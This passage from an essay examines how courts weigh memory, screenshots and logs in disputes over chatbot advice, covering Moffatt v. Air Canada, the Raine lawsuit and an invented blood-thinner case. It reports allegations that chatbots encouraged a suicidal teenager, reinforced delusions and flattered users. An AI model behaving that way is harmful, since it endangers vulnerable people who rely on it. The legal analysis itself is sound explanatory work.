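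Jackman called it "logically, ethically and grammatically wrong" to put a conversation in quotation marks when the witness remembers only the gist. Nobody can reconstruct the exact wording from the gist, and quotation marks make a vague memory look precise. He cited fuzzy-trace theory and set out principles for future cases. Under these principles, witnesses who remember only the gist should give it in indirect speech. If they also remember a particular phrase, they should put only that phrase in quotation marks.

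A chatbot user who followed these principles might write: *The chatbot told me I could stop my tablets. I remember the word "safely". I don't remember how it put the rest.* If part of the log turns up, the court can search it for "safely", even though this statement looks weaker than an invented quotation.

The exact words can still decide a case. Jackman quotes an earlier judgment, *Watson v Foxman*, to show that a statement may be misleading only because of one word or a missing qualification. He adds that the court needs enough precision to be reasonably satisfied, and that in many cases the gist is enough. For example, the exact wording hardly matters to the claim "It told me bleach was safe to drink", but it is almost all that matters to "It told me to stop" if the answer may have been "some people stop".

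In *Conversational evidence*, two barristers and two memory researchers (Stowe, Vial and colleagues) report that the New South Wales Court of Appeal has since approved the judgment. They argue that courts should sometimes also hear a witness's general impression, such as "My strong impression was that we agreed". Such an impression would be poor evidence of a chatbot's words but could be much better evidence of what the user understood, which matters when the dispute is about why the user acted. Lawyers have kept arguing over the judgment, and Mondaq's *Is your affidavit logically grammatically and ethically wrong* covers later decisions said to challenge it.

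English business courts have addressed a related problem, that witnesses absorb what their lawyers show them. According to Mills & Reeve's summary of the rules, a statement must be in the witness's own words and list the documents the witness looked at to refresh their memory. If a chatbot user gave such a statement, the list would show whether they had reread the log before describing the conversation.

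### What Moffatt proved, and how

The best-known decision about a chatbot's advice involved little dispute over what the chatbot had said. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

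Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and had emailed it to the airline, whose representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

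The answer also linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers decided that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. A court could decide differently if the answer itself included a warning, or if the advice came from a general chatbot with no company policy behind it.

Memory mattered more to the size of the award. Moffatt remembered an Air Canada employee saying on the phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The airline offered nothing to contradict this recollection, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning she assumed Air Canada had held back evidence that would have hurt its case. Air Canada knew its own fares and could easily have proved the figure wrong if it was. Rivers used $380 to calculate damages of $650.88.

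Rivers also believed Moffatt's claim that they wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price. Nobody could check this directly, but it was consistent with Moffatt's actions. They had looked into reduced fares beforehand and applied for a refund on 17 November, the day before the return flight. The tribunal works informally, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. A higher court with more at stake would probably test such claims much harder.

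### When both sides have the log

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Their complaint quotes many of them and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

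The two sides disagree about how to interpret the chat log, and neither relies on anyone's memory of what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had been suicidal before he used it. His family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Both counts could be right, because a message that recommends a helpline can also mention suicide. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote when Adam was in the most danger, and outsiders can't check the context while the transcripts are sealed.

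The Raines could open their son's phone, but other relatives have to ask the company for the chats. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate says that OpenAI declined to hand over the full chat history, so it had to begin its case with the videos her son had posted of some of his chats.

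A dead user's relatives have a strong reason to want the whole log, because without it they can't know whether the chatbot warned the user or how the user had prompted it. But the user may have told the chatbot things that they deliberately kept from those relatives. In most American states, the law on dead people's digital accounts generally gives an executor the content of private messages only if the user had agreed. Its drafters had services such as email in mind, and how the law applies to a chatbot's answers is unclear. A sensible compromise would be for a court to order disclosure to a neutral examiner instead of to the family.

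In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies with concerns about chatbots that flatter users, encourage delusions or have harmful conversations with children. An attorney general who wants to prove a pattern of such behavior can seek records of many conversations, so one user's faulty memory should matter less than in a private suit.

### Who should lose when the log is missing?

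A person who sues normally has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A user without a log therefore starts at a disadvantage, and some people would shift the burden of proof to the company.

The case for shifting the burden of proof to the company is that it can store text cheaply, knows which model version and hidden instructions were in use, and is far more aware than its users that a dispute may arise. If missing logs always helped companies, they would have a reason to delete logs quickly. Users also delete chats for innocent reasons. For example, someone might use a privacy feature as the company intended, to clear a conversation about depression so that a violent partner won't find it.

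If a company lost every dispute for which it had no log, it would have to keep every chat, including those users had asked it to erase. Hundreds of millions of people would lose privacy to help the few who sue. The rule would also invite false claims. A dishonest user could delete a harmless conversation, wait for the company's copy to disappear and then make up what the chatbot had said. An honest user with a distorted memory could win just as easily.

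Under existing law, the consequences of a missing record mostly depend on who was at fault for its loss. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* quotes an English passage that lets a judge draw inferences from a missing document when the person relying on memory is responsible for its absence. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the loss harms the other side, the court can act to remedy the harm. It can tell a jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it.

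This is better than shifting the burden of proof in every case. A user who deleted a chat before anything went wrong should face no penalty beyond the difficulty of proving the claim, but one who deleted it after calling a lawyer should expect the court to assume that the chat would have hurt their case. A company that erased a chat on its normal schedule has done nothing wrong, unless someone had already told it about the harm. This would work much better if every chatbot had a simple way to report harm and prevent the conversation from being deleted, since few injured people know that they should write to a company's lawyers within 30 days.

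Companies could also keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted conversation, a short code that they calculate from the text but can't turn back into it. If a user later produced a copy, anyone with the code could check whether it was genuine. This would catch altered copies without storing the conversations themselves, but it wouldn't help if no copy survived.

### A dispute with half a log

In an invented case, a man who takes a blood thinner is due to have a tooth out. On Monday evening he asks a chatbot about the extraction and stops taking his tablets. On Wednesday he deletes that conversation because it also covered an embarrassing problem. On Saturday he has a stroke. Two weeks later his daughter emails the company and asks it to keep all his chats. The company still has Monday's chat, but nobody acts on her email, and its software erases the chat on schedule. A second conversation,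 from Tuesday, survives.

He says the chatbot told him to stop and never suggested asking his dentist. The company says he must have pressed for the answer, and that its chatbot would have told him to ask his dentist.

| Evidence | Did it tell him to stop? | Did he lead it there? | Did it cause him to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to his daughter on Monday night: "Chatbot says stop the blood thinners till the tooth's out" | Good support for the gist, unless he misread the answer | Doesn't help | Fits his story |
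| His message in Tuesday's chat: "I stopped last night like you said. Can I have wine?" | Good support, but from the same person | Doesn't help | Strong, because he gave his reason before he was ill |
| The chatbot's saved note from Monday: "User plans to stop blood thinner" | Shows that stopping came up | Could fit either side | Could fit either side |
| Tablets left in his pill box from Monday night | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Confirms when he stopped |
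| Replay: 95% of 400 answers advise asking a dentist or doctor | Doesn't help, as it counted only referrals | Doesn't help, as it used neutral questions | Doesn't help |

A court would probably find that the chatbot discussed stopping, and that the user took this as advice and stopped because of it. But the court would have almost no evidence of whether he had pressed the chatbot for the answer except his memory, and people remember that kind of thing badly.

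The replay matters most for the missing warning. It suggests that only 5% of answers leave out the advice to ask someone. Suppose that 15% of people who received that advice would deny it when asked directly, roughly the share of items that clinic patients couldn't recall correctly even with a prompt, and that everyone who didn't receive it would say so. The odds that he received no such advice are then

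$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{1}{0.15} \approx 0.35,$$

or a probability of about 26%. This is too low, because people who are told to ask a dentist often do, and so never come to harm. If the advice halves the number who stop without asking, the odds double and the probability rises to about 41%.

He would therefore fail to prove that there was no warning. Shifting the burden of proof to the company wouldn't change the result, because on these figures the company could show that a warning was more likely than not. The burden of proof affects the outcome only when the two possibilities are almost equally likely.

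An adverse inference, meaning a presumption that the lost chat was unfavourable to the company, could change the result. But the software erased Monday's chat without anyone reading it, so the deletion isn't evidence of what the chat contained. The inference would instead penalise the company for ignoring the daughter's email. A US federal court couldn't draw it unless the company had meant to deprive him of the chat, though it could let the jury hear about the email.

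His best argument may depend only on Tuesday's chat, not Monday's. On Tuesday he told the chatbot that he had stopped taking a blood thinner, and the log shows that it answered only his question about wine. The company could reply that he had already stopped by then, but he didn't have the stroke until Saturday, so a warning on Tuesday would have given him four days to call his doctor.
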